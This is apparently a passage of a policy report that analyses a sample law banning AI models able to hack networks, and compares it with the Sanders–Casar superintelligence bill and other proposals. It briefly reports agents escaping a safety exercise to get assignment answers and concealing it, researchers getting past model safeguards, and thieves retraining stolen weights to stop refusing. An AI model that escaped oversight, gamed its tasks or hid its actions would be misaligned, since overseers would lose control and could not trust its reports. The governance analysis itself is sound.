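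4. **Exceptions.** An independent body may approve named projects that look for weaknesses in networks whose owners have agreed. Each approval sets security conditions and lasts at most six months. The computing facility sends its usage records directly to the body. Government agencies need the same approval. The body may not approve release to the public.
5. **Reporting.** The developer tells the authority within four working days if a model succeeds even once in a test of this ability. It reports within 24 hours if a model enters an outside system without permission or if someone steals a model, whether or not anybody suffers harm.
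6. **Consequence.** The authority may suspend a model at once for up to 30 days if it gives written reasons, and only a court may extend the suspension. A developer that breaks this law loses all revenue from the model and pays up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. While it remains in breach or refuses the test, no company in the country may sell or host its models or supply it with computing power.

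### Trigger and starting point

The draft's first clause applies to a model based only on what it can do. A ban on "AI systems designed for cyberattacks and likely to cause significant harm" would be weaker because it would miss general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. It would also include a harm requirement, and the one in the ban on manipulation is so hard to prove that it supports leaving this one out.

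The clause is strict because it requires testing without safeguards, so it covers even a model that refuses nearly every harmful request. Honest customers might therefore lose an excellent coding assistant. The British tests would not yet prove that Astra falls under the draft, because the models started with some access and nobody was responding to alarms. They would still be ample reason to order a test.

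Another option is to ban the behaviour. *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, lists "no breaking into computer systems" as a possible red line and calls for red lines that are clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and universal. A break-in is easier to define than an ability because it is an event, but a ban on break-ins alone does nothing until one happens. The draft includes this ban as the last sentence of clause 2.

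The weak wording for the starting point is "no provider may place such a model on the market". That wording suits the ban on social scoring, but it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaping a safety exercise to find the answers to their assignment and trying to hide what they were doing. Under clause 2, the escape itself would count as a release.

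The clause could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers restrictions on open release or online access to be a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks speech before publication. American courts seldom allow this. The paper also says that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, so a government might defend a ban on publishing weights more easily than a ban on offering a chatbot.

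### Test and exceptions

If a law covered models that "perform at the level of a skilled hacker in appropriate evaluations", the developer would argue about what "skilled" and "appropriate" mean. The draft gives a number instead, to avoid the gap in the ban on sexual deepfakes, which requires a "reproducible" outcome but doesn't state how often the system must produce it.

The test is demanding for the authority too. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. At that rate, 100 attempts would take 1,540 hours, so the authority would have to run at least three copies of the network throughout the four weeks. A developer must also be able to challenge the result in court, so its experts would need to see the secret network, and the authority could not safely reuse it. The AI Security Institute spent five months on Zero Energy, so the authority would need several networks in reserve.

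Clause 4, which covers exceptions, requires approval for each project. A security company could get approval to attack the networks of twelve hospitals for six months, with the hospitals' agreement, but it could not then keep the model for other customers. A clause that read "this law does not apply to national security or legitimate security research" would be weak because anyone can claim a legitimate purpose. The ban on live facial recognition also shows the danger of letting a government decide whether its own use is exempt.

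*Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the American think tank Third Way, would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access to a new model and open it to others later. The draft allows access only for the defenders. If legislators also allowed a later public release, they would need another test for when the defenders had fixed enough vulnerabilities.

### Reporting and consequence

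The wording "Developers shall report serious incidents without undue delay" may not be enough. The AI Act imposes a similar duty, and Bastians and Herbosch point out that an AI break-in may not count as a serious incident there if it causes no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". A court could disagree with the guidelines, so clause 5 puts the duty to report these breaches into the law itself.

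The ban on emotion recognition at work is a reason to require early reporting, because much of the evidence an inspector needs is inside the company. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American advocacy group, would require developers to disclose each quarter how far they have automated their own research, and to report material changes within four business days. The draft borrows that deadline. However, a developer that runs no tests has nothing to report, so the authority has to order tests of its own.

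The usual penalty is a capped fine, which a developer can treat as a cost of releasing first. Clause 6 also takes the revenue from the release. The ban on face scraping would give authorities little more power over Clearview AI than they already had, so the clause cuts off sales and computing power too.

Suspension needs limits because governments can misuse it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, War on the Rocks, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The order came within about 24 hours of Amazon researchers reportedly finding a way past the models' safeguards. According to the article, it was unclear whether anyone else had validated the finding, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Under clause 6, the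 government could have acted just as quickly, but it would have had to give its reasons.

### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 100 attempts. Under the draft, its developer has to report the successes but may sell the model. The draft works as a bright-line rule because applying it takes no judgment, but the model is still dangerous. At $168 a run, a criminal would spend about $2,100 for each successful break-in, or more if failed runs cost more. If failures alert one company's defenders before he succeeds, he can try other companies.

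Chance also affects the result. The table shows how likely the ban is to apply to models of different ability, under the draft and under a shorter test with the same 10% threshold.

| True success rate | 3 successes needed in 30 attempts | 10 successes needed in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 3% |
| 10% | 59% | 55% |
| 20% | 96% | 99.8% |

The longer test is much fairer to the weakest of these models and almost never misses the strongest. A model exactly on the threshold has a roughly even chance of passing either test. If its developer could run the 100-attempt test three times and keep the best result, the model would have a more than 80% chance of passing at least once. The draft should therefore allow only one retest of an unchanged model. Legislators could also impose lighter duties, such as checking customers' identities, on developers of models with between one and nine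 successes.

### A model whose weights are stolen

Suppose a company has approval to use a model on its own network, and the model refuses every request to attack anyone else. Thieves then copy the weights and train the model to stop refusing. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Under a law that called for testing models with their safeguards on, this one might have counted as harmless until it was stolen. Under the draft, the company needed approval from the start, and the approving body could have required protection against theft. For example, if data could leave the servers at no more than one megabyte a second, copying the model over the internet would take more than four days, and staff might notice.

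The draft is of little use after the theft. The company reports it within 24 hours and the authority can warn likely targets, but the authority cannot enforce an order against the thieves. If the company met every security condition, it has not broken the law, and victims of later attacks would have to sue under ordinary liability rules. Legislators could make anyone who holds such a model liable for the consequences of its theft, regardless of fault, which might lead some companies to delete the model.

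### An agency that claims a defence exception

An intelligence agency might run such a model on its own computers and insist that the law cannot apply to defence, but Clause 4 has no general exemption for it to claim. The agency could get approval to test a ministry's network, because the ministry can agree, but not to spy on a foreign government, which would never agree.

This is probably where the draft would fail politically. Few governments would give up such a tool while their rivals kept it. The EU could not impose the clause on intelligence agencies, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The World Economic Forum article calls for universal red lines, but even its proposed ban on physical attacks by AI would allow authorised military use.

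A national parliament could pass the clause and still struggle to enforce it, because the agency runs its own computing facility and would be supplying the usage records for its own inspection. The approving body would need members with security clearance and the right to visit the facility without notice. The draft works better against the agency's private suppliers, who could not justify having the model without approval by citing a customer's purpose.

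### A foreign developer that refuses inspection

Suppose a foreign developer sells a model online and refuses to let anyone test it with its safeguards removed. The authority may presume that the model has the prohibited ability, and local companies must stop selling or hosting it. If the developer earns much of its income in the country, it will probably agree to a test.

The developer may have a good reason to refuse, such as fear that inspectors will copy its model for a local rival. Testing on the developer's own premises would reduce that risk. The draft should also require the authority to have some evidence, for example the model's published scores, before it demands a test. Otherwise a government could use the clause to exclude foreign competitors. A court might accept the presumption as grounds for keeping a product off the market, but not for a fine of 10% of turnover.

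The draft fails against a developer that sells nothing in the country and publishes its weights. Local cloud companies could not host the model, but anyone could download it and run it privately. Only the developer's own government could stop the release, and it might not want to.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar has a much broader trigger. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill also bans any system with at least one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

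One of the six is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. This resembles the draft's trigger, but it states no level of difficulty, so it might include a model that can only get into a badly protected school server. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it. Reason observes that the sponsors said today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would ban current products.

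The bill is stronger than the draft on timing because it forbids developing, possessing or funding such a system, as well as deploying it inside or outside a company. It therefore covers laboratory models, but honest testing could incriminate the developer.

The sponsors leave the test to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would write the rules and review models with advice from a scientific board. This avoids writing a test into the bill that soon becomes too easy, but developers could not tell from the bill how the department would measure a trait.

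Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The department would therefore learn about a model earlier than under clause 5. The bill looks less suited to defenders who need an exception. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A company that protects hospitals would want to keep that ability and use it under supervision.

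The same summary covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. The sample draft could use a similar phrase to cover models that would gain those capabilities after a few hours of extra training, but it would have to define "easily", for instance by the computing power required.

The penalties are the bill's most serious problem. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Severe penalties may deter people whom a fine would not. But American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a phrase like "could lead to" leaves the bill open to that challenge.

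### The framework in Just Security

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) focus on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. They argue that this process can be "constrained in ways that can be verified, reported, and independently audited".

This approach has a better starting point than the sample draft, because constraints on development apply before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. Independent audits would also help with the test and with reporting, because an auditor who can see the whole process would notice if a developer avoided bad results by not running tests.

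A rule about process does not replace a trigger, though. A developer can follow every required step and still end up with a model that breaks into well-defended networks. An auditor could confirm that the company made 100 honest attempts, but the law would have to specify what ten successes mean, who may grant exceptions, and what happens if the company releases the model anyway. The audits would work best alongside a prohibition like the one in the draft.

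### Who should update the threshold

The EU can change Article 5 only by passing another law. The European Parliament and Council adopted the bans on sexual material through the ordinary legislative procedure, after sending the draft to national parliaments and getting opinions from the European Central Bank and two advisory committees. Elected politicians voted on the bans, so a company that dislikes them cannot easily call them the work of unaccountable experts.

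The drawback is delay. A little over eleven months passed between the start of the Grok scandal and the day the new bans took effect. That was quick, because a suitable bill was already under way. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it grows about fivefold in eleven months.

A technical body could act faster. The AI Act already lets the Commission change its computing threshold of 10²⁵ calculations more quickly, through a delegated act. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. But the EU treaties allow delegation only for the "non-essential" parts of a law. Replacing one test network with another would probably qualify, but adding a new forbidden ability probably would not.

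Treaties can be slower, even when a simplified procedure lets members make changes without renegotiating the treaty. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months, until June 2020, to add Novichok agents to its list of the most dangerous chemicals.

Speed also has drawbacks. If ten successes in 100 attempts can cost a company a tenth of its turnover, whoever changes the ten to a five has considerable power. Many of the people qualified to choose the number work for the developers, used to, or hope to. The fastest method is an order from a minister. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6, in effect creating a system of control before Congress had passed one.

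Legislators should decide which ability to forbid, who can grant exceptions and how large the penalties are. A technical body should choose the test network, the budget and the required number of successes, publish its reasons, and review these choices at least twice a year. It should be able to loosen the test as well as tighten it, because better defences may make an old model harmless.

A change that tightens the test could take effect at once and lapse after a year unless legislators confirmed it, since a mistake would only lose a company some sales. A change that loosens the test should wait until legislators have had three months to object, because a developer might publish the weights before the body corrects a mistake, and published weights can't be recalled.
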